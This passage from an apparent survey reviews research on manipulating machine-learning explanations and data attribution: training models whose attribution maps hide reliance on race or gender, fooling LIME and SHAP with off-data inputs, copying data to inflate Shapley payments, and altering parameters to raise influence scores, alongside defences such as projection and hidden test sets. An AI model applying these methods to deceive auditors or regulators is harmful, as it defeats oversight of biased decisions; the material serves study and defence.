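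Tang and colleagues proposed training the network on extra copies of each image, shifted at right angles to the explanation, and penalising any change in the prediction. A network whose predictions do not change under these shifts behaves near each image like the one-layer model $g(w^\top x)$, in which a small change to the input can rescale the attribution scores but cannot reorder them. The method needs only predictions and gradients, whereas penalising changes in the explanation directly would have required second derivatives for every training image.

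They compared it with softplus activations alone, using MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images of the same size. The table shows how much of the original explanation remained after the largest attack, which could change each pixel by up to 8 per cent of the brightness range. The targeted attack was meant to make the explanation highlight a chosen square of the image, and the untargeted attack was meant to lower the scores of the 50 most important pixels.

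| Data and attack | Rank correlation, softplus only | Rank correlation, stable training | Top-k overlap, softplus only | Top-k overlap, stable training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, untargeted | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST, targeted | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| MNIST, untargeted | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| MNIST, targeted | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Even with stable training, a fifth to a third of the most important pixels no longer ranked among the most important after an attack. Against the smallest targeted attack on MNIST, the network with stable training kept slightly fewer of these pixels than the one with softplus alone (0.70 against 0.73). As Tang and colleagues trained against larger changes, accuracy fell from 88.7 to 86.7 per cent on FashionMNIST but hardly changed on MNIST. Both data sets are very easy, and success on them may not carry over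 to larger ones, as *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* found for adversarial training.

Stable training also depends on the honesty of whoever trains the model. A hospital can use it to guard against someone who tampers with scans, but it doesn't protect a regulator from a bank that wants its explanations to mislead.

### A model with misleading maps for every image

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) examined this second threat in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*. They imagined a developer whose model for predicting incomes relies on race and sex. A regulator will measure the model's accuracy on fresh data and inspect its explanations, but does not have the training data or any earlier version of the model. Rather than removing the bias, the developer trains the model a little further, both to classify correctly and to produce the desired explanations.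 When Heo and colleagues did this with census data on incomes, LRP no longer gave race and sex the high scores it had given them in the original model, and accuracy was essentially unchanged.

This works because many models can classify the same data about equally well. Two decision boundaries may put every test image on the correct side and still have very different slopes near those images. Ordinary training rewards correct classifications, so a developer can choose among the slopes.

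Heo and colleagues ran their main experiments on ImageNet with three image networks. They targeted LRP and Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the activity of a late layer to produce a coarse map of the important regions. They tried to make the maps highlight the frame of the picture, to lower the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, and to shift the map's centre of mass. In a fourth experiment, they made pictures containing both an elephant and a fire engine and tried to swap the explanations for the two.

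The table gives the percentage of images on which each change succeeded, by the researchers' own thresholds. They tested the first three changes on 10,000 validation images not used in the further training, and the swap on 200 composite images.

| Change to the maps | Method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the frame | LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Highlight the frame | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
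| Lower the top pixels | LRP | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Lower the top pixels | Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Move the centre | LRP | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Move the centre | Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Explain the elephant by the fire engine | LRP | 94.5 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| Explain the elephant by the fire engine | Grad-CAM | 1.0 | 76.0 | 4.0 |

Hiding the important pixels was much more reliable than substituting a specific false explanation, which hardly ever worked on DenseNet121. But hiding those pixels may be enough for a developer who wants to conceal a bias.

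The altered models lost between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points of accuracy, about 1.6 on average. A regulator who receives only the finished model has no earlier accuracy figure to compare with. A model's predictions can also change while its accuracy stays the same, because it can gain some correct answers while losing others.

Heo and colleagues tested whether the altered models really did use different parts of the picture, which would make their new maps accurate. Using a DenseNet121 whose top pixels they had hidden from Grad-CAM, they disturbed pixels in order of importance and measured how fast the prediction deteriorated. The order given by the original map damaged the altered model's predictions about as much as the original model's, while the order given by the new map did less damage than a random order. The altered model was evidently still relying on the regions highlighted by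 the original map.

Heo and colleagues thought such a manipulation would be hard to detect, and adding random noise to the weights neither exposed nor undid it. But their own pixel test could have exposed it, because an examiner can run the test on the altered model alone, and a map that does worse than chance is clearly wrong. The test would not show what the model was using instead.

A second attribution method may also reveal the problem. When the researchers manipulated VGG19 so that LRP highlighted the frame, Grad-CAM also highlighted it on only 0.8 per cent of images, compared with 42.1 per cent on ResNet50. But attribution methods often disagree even without manipulation, so a conflict between two maps is weak evidence of it.

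Adversarial training did not prevent the attack. Averaging worked better, as it had against altered images. Producing convincing false maps under SmoothGrad lowered VGG19's top-5 accuracy (how often the correct label is among the model's top five predictions) by about 10 percentage points. That loss would be hard to hide from anyone who knows how well similar networks perform.

### Gradients that the data leave open

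Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) explained in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* why the owner of a model has so much freedom to alter its explanations. Their example is a bank that decides loans mainly by the applicant's gender and wants the explanations to point to finances. The bank controls the model and can choose which entries the application form contains.

Suppose that everyone pays 40 per cent of their income in tax, and that the bank's form asks for both amounts. On a graph of tax against income, all real applicants lie on one straight line. Now compare two models:

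$$f = 0.1\,x_{\text{income}},\qquad \tilde f = 0.25\,x_{\text{tax}}.$$

Since tax is 0.4 times income, the two models give every real applicant the same score. Their gradients are $(0.1,\,0)$ and $(0,\,0.25)$, so only income matters in the first explanation and only tax in the second. Testing can distinguish the models only if it includes an invented applicant whose tax is not 0.4 times income.

There are infinitely many such models. The expression $0.4\,x_{\text{income}}-x_{\text{tax}}$ is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add any multiple $\lambda$ of it to $f$ without changing a decision. The gradient becomes $(0.1+0.4\lambda,\,-\lambda)$, and $\lambda=-0.25$ gives $\tilde f$. These models must share only the slope along the line, where the score rises by 0.1 when income rises by 1 and tax by 0.4.

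Images allow much more freedom than this form. A picture has $D$ pixels, but realistic pictures vary in a much smaller number of directions, $d$, and lie on a curved surface rather than a line. Anders and colleagues proved that for any model and any target explanation, a second model exists that agrees with the first everywhere on the surface and whose explanation $h$ is close to the target $h^t$:

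$$\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}(h_i-h^t_i)^2\;\le\;\frac dD.$$

The reasoning is the same as for the loan form. Agreement on the surface fixes the $d$ components of the gradient that point along it, and the second model can match the target exactly in the other $D-d$. If scores are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, each fixed component adds at most 1 to the sum. The researchers worked with about 30 directions for FashionMNIST, which has 784 pixels, so the bound is about 0.04. The bound for the form with income and tax is one half, which guarantees much less.

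In their loan example, the bank starts with a linear model that gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income 0.1, and then adds tax to the form. It cannot reduce the weight on gender, because men and women with the same income must keep their different scores. But it can give income and tax enormous weights that cancel out for every real applicant. Gender's share of the total gradient then falls from 90 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. The trick is not very subtle in this simple form, because an examiner might well ask why two closely related entries have huge weights with opposite signs.

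The theorem guarantees that a suitable model exists, but researchers still have to find it through training. Anders and colleagues trained networks on three sets of small images (MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10) until the explanations displayed the number 42, whatever the image contained. The explanation maps scored about 0.8 out of 1 for visual similarity to this target, including on test images. The researchers reported a change in accuracy of about 0.2 per cent, which fits the results for MNIST and FashionMNIST, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points.

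#### Projecting the explanation onto the data

As a remedy, Anders and colleagues proposed keeping only the part of the gradient that points along directions in which real data vary. On the loan form this direction is $(1,\,0.4)$. Projecting either gradient onto it gives $(0.086,\,0.034)$, so the explanations of the two models are the same. The projected gradients of any two models match if the models agree on the whole data surface. In experiments, the projected maps of the original and altered networks looked very similar. The researchers also trained networks specifically to change the projected maps, but had much less success than with ordinary maps.

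The directions are hard to find. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues estimated them from each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. The nearest neighbours of a CIFAR-10 photograph are too different from it for this method, so they trained a separate network to learn the directions, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They described finding the directions for larger images, such as those in ImageNet, as computationally intensive and challenging.

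Projection also discards information that an investigator may want. It cannot show whether the bank's model used income or tax, because the two cannot be told apart in the real data. That hardly matters when both entries are harmless, but if a forbidden entry closely tracked a permitted one, projection would divide the credit between them whichever one the model used. The bank would also regain some of its influence over the result if it supplied the sample from which the examiner estimated the directions.

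### Unrealistic inputs in LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP do not use gradients, but they too depend on how a model behaves away from real data. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) considers an organisation that wants to use a discriminatory model for decisions about bail, parole or credit. Regulators can submit any record and see the model's output, and they use LIME or SHAP to look for bias. The organisation controls the model and has a sample of real records. Many of the altered records that LIME and SHAP generate do not resemble real ones, so a model could treat them differently without affecting any real decision.

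The researchers tested this on data about reoffending (the COMPAS data set), crime rates in American communities, and German loan applicants. They started with models that decided by race alone, or by gender alone for the loans, and then built versions intended to make an innocuous feature appear decisive. The table shows how often the new version displaced the sensitive feature from first place in the explanation, and how often it made the same decision as the original. All figures are percentages of the records held back for testing.

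| Data set | Displaced in LIME | Same decision, LIME version | Displaced in SHAP | Same decision, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 100 | 100 | 84 | 91 |
| Crime in communities | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| German loans | 91 | 100 | 85 | 80 |

The manipulation worked almost completely against LIME and changed none of the model's decisions. The results for SHAP are weaker than they first appear. On the crime data, SHAP never ranked the sensitive feature first, but a quarter of the model's decisions had also changed, so the hidden discrimination was not quite the same.

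SHAP was even more resistant when the researchers spread the false credit over two innocuous features, ranking race first in roughly 30 per cent of cases. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that SHAP's scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread credit over several features. An attack built for LIME did not work on SHAP. Changing LIME's settings did not protect it.

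Because every original model relied on a single feature, these figures may not apply to one in which race is one factor among many.

The manipulation failed when the altered records were hard to distinguish from real ones, which suggests keeping those records realistic as a defence. Sarpong and Commey describe two ways for a Shapley method to treat an absent feature. The marginal version fills it in from reference data, ignoring the other features, which can create records that no real person could have. The conditional version averages the predictions for people who have the same values for the features that are present, which keeps the data realistic.

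Suppose an applicant's score is 10 points above average under both loan models. The marginal version assigns all 10 points to income for the model that uses income, and all 10 to tax for the model that uses tax. The conditional version assigns 5 points to each for both models, because either amount reveals the other. A bank then could not change the explanation by switching models, but the explanation would also credit an entry that the model never uses, which is the same loss of information as with projection.

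The conditional version is also hard to compute. Few past applicants will share four entries with a new one, and even fewer will match when the form has dozens of entries, so someone has to model how the entries vary together. Errors in that model cause errors in the scores.

### When the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests

Some misleading explanations require no change to the model. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this risk in *Fairwashing*. They showed that someone can explain an unfair model with a list of simple rules chosen to match its decisions closely and to look fair.

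Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, centre a general argument on this freedom of choice. The argument concerns methods such as LIME and SHAP, which explain a single decision after a complex model has made it. The paper distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, a developer looking for faults in a model wants the most informative explanation available. In an adversarial setting, a bank that has refused a loan may prefer an explanation that the applicant cannot contest.

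They examined the European Union's data protection law and the draft AI Act then under negotiation. In their reading, neither created a general duty to explain every automated decision. Where the law does call for explanations, they found that these are mainly meant to build trust and to let people act, for instance by challenging a decision or improving their next application. Both purposes require the explanation to be true, and a false one may lead an applicant to change the wrong thing.

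The next premise is that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Different attribution methods measure different properties of the model, and there is no correct answer to rank them against. The bank can therefore choose a convenient explanation without tampering with anything. Bordt and colleagues list four things it can vary: the method, its settings, the model and the reference data.

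Their experiments show how much these choices can matter. On a set of diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but the two models' SHAP scores could differ clearly even for a patient on whom they agreed. In an artificial example with two groups of people, comparing a person with their own group rather than with everyone moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other. For each applicant in the German loan data, the experiments produced more than 100 different explanations of the form "you would have received the loan if this had been different", and the bank could pick any of them.

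An outside examiner doesn't solve the problem, in their view. Even to check that an explanation is related to the decision, the examiner must be able to submit records to the model. With that access, the examiner could test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women on independent data, which would make the bank's explanations redundant. If the examiner also received the source code and training data, they could easily rule out crude manipulation, but they would still have no standard for calling one reasonable method more correct than another.

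Bordt and colleagues concede that these explanations are useful when everyone wants the same thing, and that tests can exclude methods that are plainly unreasonable. They leave open how much an examiner can learn by submitting records. They expect simple models that people can read directly to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested such models in an adversarial setting.

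Much of their argument depends on the bank making the choices, so the best reply is to have someone else make them. A regulator could commit to the method, its settings and the reference data before seeing the model, and then run the method itself. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey helps with making those choices. It treats the manipulation of attribution maps as well documented and offers a ten-item checklist of assumptions that anyone reporting such scores should state, including the reference point and how absent features are treated. Stating these assumptions lets readers see convenient choices, though it does not repair the method. Projection or the conditional Shapley value could then remove much of the freedom to manipulate attributions through the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

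Bordt and colleagues are closer to this position than their title suggests. They accept that an examiner's tests may resemble existing explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs and runs them. They object mainly to explanations that the bank produces in its own defence.

The reply still lets the bank choose among models that are about equally accurate but differ on some real applicants, as the linear regression and the random forest did on patients. It also does little for an applicant who receives only a letter listing the main reasons for a refusal, since she has no access to the model.

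## Why attacks on data attribution were studied later

Before 2024, most published attacks on explanations targeted feature attributions. In September 2024, Yadav and colleagues wrote that whether anyone could manipulate data attribution, and influence functions in particular, "has not been explored". In another paper that month, Wang and colleagues made the weaker claim that there was "little to no systematic research" on the subject.

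The first claim is wrong if taken literally, because Ghorbani and colleagues changed influence rankings in 2017 by altering the test image. Yadav and colleagues cite that study, but only as an example of corrupting feature attributions. Their conclusion that past work focused mostly on feature attributions is more accurate, and it is repeated on UCSD ML, their university's machine learning blog.

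A survey from the previous year supports this weaker version. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) reviewed more than 50 papers. Its main table of attacks lists 25 studies and the explanation methods each one examined, none of which is a data attribution method. The entry for Ghorbani and colleagues lists only three feature attribution methods, although the text mentions their attack on influence functions in one sentence. Five of the studies poison data to change explanations such as SHAP scores, not which training examples a prediction is attributed to.

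Baniecki and Biecek's survey may have missed relevant work in other fields, because they started from the main machine learning conferences and two AI journals, then followed citations. Researchers who design data markets publish some of their work elsewhere, and since 2018 they had been studying how sellers could cheat.

### Raising a Shapley payment by copying data

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, designed a market where shops, for example, can sell foot-traffic counts to logistics companies that want to forecast demand. The market trains a model on the data, charges the buyer for the gain in accuracy, and divides the money among the sellers. As the example of the twin defaulters showed, the Shapley value treats sellers of identical data more fairly than leave-one-out scores do. But a seller can exploit the fact that data cost nothing to copy.

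Suppose sellers A and B have identical data, worth 1 in total to the buyer. As with the twins, only the first to join adds anything, so each gets 1/2. Now A enters a copy of her data as a third seller. Each of the three data sets comes first in a third of the orders and gets 1/3, so A collects 2/3 and B's payment falls to 1/3. The forecast is no better, so A's gain comes entirely from B. With nine copies, A would collect 10/11.

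A only has to be able to sell under a second name. She doesn't need to know anything about the model, the buyer's task or the other data.

Copying is less profitable when the data overlap less, and it can lose money. The table gives A's total payment when the two original data sets are equally valuable and are worth 1 together.

| How the data sets combine | Value of either alone | A's payment, no copy | A's payment, one copy |
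|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Overlapping | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Unrelated | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Useful only together | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The copy makes B less likely to join first. This hurts B if his data are worth more alone than when added to A's, and helps him if they are worth less alone.

In this market each seller supplies a feature, or column of the table, rather than training examples. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, a 2019 paper, tested copying with training examples. One party had images of the digits 0 and 8, another had images of 2 and 8, and the task was to recognise all three digits. As the second party entered more copies of its data, up to four, its combined Shapley payment rose and the honest party's fell. A rough calculation suggests that four copies lower the honest party's payment from 0.50 to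 0.39, assuming a model trained on two of the digits classifies two thirds of the test images correctly and one trained on all three makes no mistakes.

Copying can also raise influence scores, for a different reason. Adding one copy of an example to a large data set usually changes the model very little. The copy then has almost the same gradient and score as the original, so the supplier's combined score nearly doubles.

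### What it costs to make copying unprofitable

Agarwal and colleagues proposed a new requirement for such markets. A seller who copies her data should be paid, for the original and the copies together, at most a small amount $\epsilon$ more than she would have been paid without copying.

The Shapley value cannot meet this requirement in the example because it pays identical data sets equally and pays out the full value. Any rule with both properties must give three identical data sets 1/3 each, so A gets 2/3. If the market cannot identify which data sets belong to A, it can meet the requirement only with a rule that lacks one of these properties.

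*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) reduces the weights in the Shapley formula to obtain a "Robust Shapley value". This value still treats identical data sets equally and pays nothing for useless data, but paying out the full value is not among its listed properties. The paper also counts the Banzhaf value as robust to copying. This older alternative to the Shapley value averages what a player adds to every possible group of the others, weighting each group equally.

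Under the Banzhaf value, A and B each get 1/2 before the copy, because each adds 1 to the empty group and nothing to the group containing the other. After the copy, each data set has four possible groups of others to join and adds value only to the empty one, so each gets 1/4. A's combined payment is still 1/2, so she gains nothing by copying. The drawback is that B's payment has halved and a quarter of the value goes unpaid. A seller could still use a copy to drive out a competitor, at no cost to herself.

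The 2019 paper kept the Shapley formula but changed how it calculated each group's value. In the digits experiment, the honest party then received as much as the original and all its copies combined.

A market could also treat everything from one seller as a single player. That would keep both properties of the Shapley value, but the market would have to check who the sellers are. Comparing the data would not be enough, because B's honestly collected data look exactly like a copy of A's. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2023 (*Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*).

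### Royalties for AI-generated music

In *Computational Copyright*, Deng and Ma (2023) proposed using data attribution to pay musicians whose recordings or compositions help train a music generator. They started from how Spotify and YouTube share revenue. Spotify collects its revenue in pools and divides each pool according to how often people play each track. YouTube must also handle videos that contain someone else's song. Its Content ID system recognises the song, and YouTube can then pass revenue from the video to the copyright owner.

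A music generator would need a similar extra step. The platform would count how often people used each generated piece, estimate which training pieces had influenced it, and pay the owners of those training pieces accordingly. Content ID cannot make that estimate, because a generated piece may contain no recognisable passage from the music that influenced it.

According to Wang and colleagues, Deng and Ma also briefly tested a few simple attacks on their own scheme, such as duplicating samples. Deng and Ma also co-authored the 2024 attack paper, which describes these tests as the only earlier exploration.

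A later version of the royalty paper, from December 2025 or after, examines how such payments might work. For a model trained on 28,000 excerpts from pop songs, the better of two attribution methods had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the results of retraining. Three measures of musical similarity had correlations of at most 0.07. Payments based on similarity would therefore often go to the wrong people, and even the better attribution method would make many mistakes.

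The payment rule also affects how much a high score is worth. In a simulation with 500 generated pieces, a rule that paid only the most influential excerpt for each piece gave 60 per cent of royalties to 1 per cent of the training excerpts. When the top 500 excerpts shared each payment equally, the best-paid 1 per cent received 2.6 per cent of royalties. Under the first rule, a supplier would have much more to gain by moving one excerpt to the top.

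The 2024 papers appear to be the first systematic studies of two kinds of attack: training a model so that chosen examples get high influence scores, and making small changes to training examples to raise their scores. Earlier researchers had altered an influence ranking by changing the test image, and had shown in theory and in experiments that copying data can raise Shapley payments.

### Possible reasons for the delay

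Yadav and colleagues suggest that attacks on data attribution were studied later because people first used influence functions for "benign debugging", while many newer uses give someone a reason to cheat. For example, a developer who looks for wrong labels in her own spam filter's training data gains nothing by falsifying the scores.

The history of data markets fits this explanation, since researchers who designed systems to pay people quickly thought about how people might abuse them. Agarwal and colleagues discussed copying in the paper that proposed their market, and Deng and Ma tested attacks alongside their royalty scheme.

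But incentives cannot explain the whole delay. In 2019, Ghorbani and Zou proposed paying for data according to its Shapley value, five years before the systematic attacks on influence scores. Part of the reason may be that researchers studying data markets concentrated on Shapley values and published for a different audience. *A Marketplace for Data*, for example, appeared at a conference on economics and computation. This explanation is an inference from where the work appeared, and nobody seems to have tested it.

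Computation was another obstacle. In the 2017 attack only the test image changed, so the inverse Hessian stayed fixed. Someone who alters the model's parameters changes the Hessian as well, and has to know how its inverse responds:

$$\frac{\partial H^{-1}}{\partial\theta_j}=-H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta_j}\,H^{-1}.$$

The middle factor contains third derivatives of the training loss, and the attacker needs the combined effect for every parameter. Yadav and colleagues report that, before they found a more efficient method, they could not fit one step of this calculation for a 206,000-parameter model on a 12-gigabyte graphics card.

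The difficulty is well documented, but there is no direct evidence that it deterred anyone. It would not have prevented copying, which requires no gradients, and one of the attacks by Wang and colleagues does not use the Hessian. It therefore better explains why attacks through the model came late than why attacks through the data did.

Attacks on data attribution may also have come later because of who receives explanations. Baniecki and Biecek describe manipulated explanations as a threat to audits and to systems that help judges decide on bail. In such cases, companies can give outsiders feature attributions without revealing their training data, but a list of influential training examples would reveal some of that data, and those examples may be other people's private records. Researchers looking for a realistic victim would therefore have found one sooner for feature attributions. This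 is also an inference, though the attacks of 2019 and 2020 support it, since several assume a regulator who inspects the explanations.

### New incentives and actual payments

By 2024, researchers had proposed several uses of data attribution, such as data pricing, that created a motive to cheat. Yadav and colleagues point out that good data are hard to collect and that some data, such as DNA records, may be impossible to change, so a seller might prefer to raise the attribution scores of the data she already has.

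Another was fairness correction. A 2022 method by Li and Liu calculates influence scores on a first model, uses them to reweight the training data, and trains a second model that should treat groups more equally. Anyone who wanted the unfairness to remain would have a reason to distort the scores.

Payments to rights holders could involve the most money. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) proposes a framework for paying musicians by attribution and cites an announcement by the streaming service Deezer that AI-generated tracks made up 44 per cent of new uploads. The paper predicts that the choice of attribution technology will increasingly affect who gets paid.

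It is unclear whether any company was paying people by influence scores, or by a similar method, in 2025 or 2026. The later version of the royalty paper suggests that this was at least not common. It describes one-time, flat-fee licensing as the main way of paying for training music, and says that the difficulty of measuring influence was preventing the use of a scheme like its own. It also reports that major record labels had called for a system similar to Content ID. Content ID pays copyright owners through a form of automated attribution, but it matches music in a video and does not estimate the influence of training data.

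The companies' own payment rules would be better evidence than research papers. Outsiders would still struggle to check that a company followed its rules, because commercial music platforms rarely disclose in full how their models work.

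## A model trainer who changes influence scores

Yadav and colleagues studied a model trainer who changes influence scores by altering the model and leaving the data alone. They released the study in September 2024, revised it a month later, and published it under a new title at the AISTATS conference in May 2026. In the published abstract, they stress how small the changes to the model can be. They still worked only with logistic regression in that version.

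Suppose the training values are 1, 2 and 6, as in the earlier example, and the test value is 4. An honest trainer estimates the mean as 3, but a dishonest one reports 5. Both estimates are 1 away from the test value, so the test loss is 0.5 either way, but the influence scores are completely different.

| Training value | Score when the estimate is 3 | Score when the estimate is 5 |
|---|---|---|
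| 1 | 2 | −4 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 |
| 6 | −3 | 1 |

Helpful examples have negative scores in this formula. An estimate of 3 is too low, and only the 6 pulls it up towards the test value. An estimate of 5 is too high, so the 6 becomes harmful and the other two examples become helpful. Both columns follow correctly from the formula, and someone who checked only the test loss could not tell which estimate had been manipulated.

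### An honest calculation from a dishonest model

In the bank's case, the attacker could be a contractor. The bank buys records from several credit agencies, hires the contractor to train a model on them, and pays each agency according to its influence scores. One agency secretly shares its income with the contractor. The contractor changes only the model's parameters, leaving the agency's records, the test set and the standard scoring formula unchanged, and keeps the model about as accurate as the honest one. He can see the training data and the test set, and he knows how the bank will calculate the scores. The earlier attacks on feature attributions by Heo, Anders, Slack and their colleagues gave a model's owner the same kind of control.

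Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, object that this is "a strong assumption". They say the attacker controls the valuation algorithm, which is somewhat overstated, because the attacker controls the model but not the score calculation. They prefer to study sellers who can change only their own data, as Wang and colleagues did in 2024.

Yadav and colleagues defend the assumption partly by noting that many earlier attacks on explanations also let the attacker change the model. They also argue that a supplier who can't easily replace or improve existing records has a reason to collude with whoever trains the model.

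*ZK-Value* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar motive for a company that runs a data market, calculates everyone's payment and earns a fee on each sale. In its example, a drug company pays a group of hospitals $1 million for patient data, and the market operator moves 5 per cent of the payments from a small rural hospital to a large client. The rural hospital sees only its own reduced payment, and privacy rules prevent the regulator from seeing the records needed to recalculate it.

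A company that trains a model therefore has the access that the attack requires by default. The motive is less common, because a company that pays for data would normally prefer to pay everyone less. It would gain from favouring one supplier only if it had a side agreement or owned some of the data itself. The hospital example is hypothetical, and neither paper documents a real case.

### Raising one example above the others

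The attacker starts with a target, a training example that should rank higher. Let $\mathcal I_{\theta'}(z)$ be the total influence of example $z$ on the test set under the altered parameters $\theta'$, and let $S$ be the set of training examples that currently rank above the target. The attacker looks for parameters that minimise

$$-\mathcal I_{\theta'}(z_{\text{target}})+\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z\in S}\mathcal I_{\theta'}(z),$$

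while staying within a distance $C$ of the honest parameters. The first term rewards a higher score for the target and the second rewards lower scores for its competitors. Examples leave $S$ as the target overtakes them, so the attack concentrates on those still ahead. The limit $C$ is meant to preserve accuracy, since a model with nearly the same parameters will usually make nearly the same predictions.

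The second term matters because a change that raises the target's score may raise other scores even more. When Yadav and colleagues tried to raise only the target's score, they succeeded for 44 to 64 per cent of targets, with a small loss of accuracy. When they also included the competitors' scores and started the search from several points, the success rates rose to between 64 and 88 per cent.

To improve the parameters step by step, the attacker needs the gradient of this objective. At each step one can write the objective as $v_1^\top H^{-1}v_2$, where $v_1$ comes from the gradients of the test losses and $v_2$ from a weighted sum of the gradients of the training losses. With $u_1=H^{-1}v_1$ and $u_2=H^{-1}v_2$, its derivative is

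$$(\nabla_\theta v_1)^\top u_2+u_1^\top(\nabla_\theta v_2)-u_1^\top(\nabla_\theta H)\,u_2.$$

The last term takes the most computation because it contains the third derivatives that made a direct calculation too large for a graphics card.

Yadav and colleagues avoided writing out these derivatives by computing $u_1$ and $u_2$ once at each step and holding them fixed. The software then only had to differentiate the single number $u_1^\top H u_2$. It can compute this number from a product of the Hessian with a vector, which Koh and Liang also used to compute ordinary influence scores. For the largest model in the study, with about 206,000 parameters, a step took about two minutes and 7 gigabytes of memory. The attack is therefore practical for a linear model of this size, but a modern language model has thousands of times as many parameters.

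### Results on three sets of images

Yadav and colleagues used ResNet50, an image network that others had trained, to turn each image into 2,048 features. They then trained a linear classifier on these features with multiclass logistic regression. The attack could change only this classifier. They used three data sets: CIFAR-10, the Oxford-IIIT Pet set with 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and Caltech-101 with 101 kinds of object. They used half of each test set to calculate the influence scores and the other half to measure accuracy.

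They attacked 50 randomly chosen targets, one at a time, and counted an attack as successful if the target reached first place. The table shows the success rates with the accuracy loss limited to 3 percentage points and with no limit. The last column shows the accuracy lost without the limit.

| Data set | Training images | Honest accuracy | Success, at most 3 points lost | Success, no limit | Points lost without limit |
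|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% | 5.5 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 3,680 | 92.2% | 88% | 94% | 5.3 |
| Caltech-101 | 6,941 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% | 7.1 |

With only 50 targets, the rates in the fourth column have a margin of error of roughly 9 to 13 points. A table in the paper that compares versions of the objective labels the same rates as success in reaching the top ten, rather than first place. Either nearly every target that entered the top ten also reached first place, or one of the two labels is wrong.

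The baseline trained a model with much more weight on the target, and its success rate was zero. The rate was high only when a much lower rank for the target counted as success, and the model's accuracy then fell sharply. The baseline probably failed because a model fits a heavily weighted example very closely. The gradient of that example's loss then shrinks towards zero, and so does its influence. A supplier therefore could not get the same result by asking the trainer to give its records more weight.

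The limit of 3 points would still let errors on Caltech-101 rise by more than half, because the honest model misclassifies only 5.1 per cent of images. A bank would probably notice the increase if it could compare the altered model with the honest one. But the contractor delivers only the altered model, and 92 per cent accuracy on 101 classes would not look suspicious by itself.

When the attacker allowed a larger distance $C$, more targets reached the top but accuracy fell further. The Pet data had the highest success rates. Yadav and colleagues expected this because it has the fewest training images, and so the fewest images for a target to outrank. The data sets differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

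A dishonest agency would probably have many records to promote. In another experiment, the attacker tried to move groups of up to 100 images into the top $k$ places. Success was greatest when the group was larger than $k$, since any of its members could take a place. For a group of fixed size, success fell as $k$ grew and the attacker had more places to fill. If the bank pays only for the few highest-ranked records, an agency with many records can benefit whichever of them reach the top.

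#### A test set that the trainer has not seen

The attack is less reliable if someone calculates the scores on test images that the trainer did not use. Targets tended to rank lower on the half of each test set that was hidden from the trainer. The attack therefore had a higher success rate when a target only had to stay within a larger top $k$.

A bank could use this by keeping its test set secret until the contractor has delivered the model. Secrecy would protect a prize for first place better than it would protect payments spread over many places. The defence is only partial, because the hidden images came from the same data set as the others, and a change that promotes an example on one sample of test images will often promote it on another.

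#### Which examples are easiest to move

Examples that already ranked very high or very low were easier targets than those in the middle of the ranking. Yadav and colleagues found that this is because the scores of these high- and low-ranked examples respond more strongly to changes in the parameters.

An influence ranking has the most helpful examples at one end and the most harmful at the other, whichever sign convention the software uses. The attack therefore suits data that an unmanipulated ranking would place last, such as mislabeled records, and a supplier of bad data could gain more from it than a supplier of average data.

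### An example that no model can promote

Some targets never reached the top, even when the attacker could sacrifice any amount of accuracy. This led Yadav and colleagues to prove that promotion is sometimes impossible. For logistic regression and any rank $k$, they constructed a training set, a test set and a target such that no parameters put the target in the top $k$.

The construction for first place has one test example, whose first feature is 1, other features are 0, and label is 1. The target is an identical training example. The training set also includes a mirror example with the same label but a first feature of −1. Every other training example has a single non-zero feature, which it shares with no other example.

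Only the target and the mirror example involve the first feature, so their scores depend on one coefficient, $w$. With $n$ training examples, the influence formula gives

$$\mathcal I(\text{target})=-\frac n2\,e^{-w},\qquad \mathcal I(\text{mirror})=\frac n2.$$

(The printed proof gives somewhat different sizes for these scores, but the signs, which are all the argument depends on, are the same.) The target's score is negative and the mirror's is positive for every value of $w$, so the mirror always ranks above the target. Changing the model changes the size of the target's effect on the coefficient but not its direction. To keep the target out of the top $k$, Yadav and colleagues add $k$ copies of the mirror.

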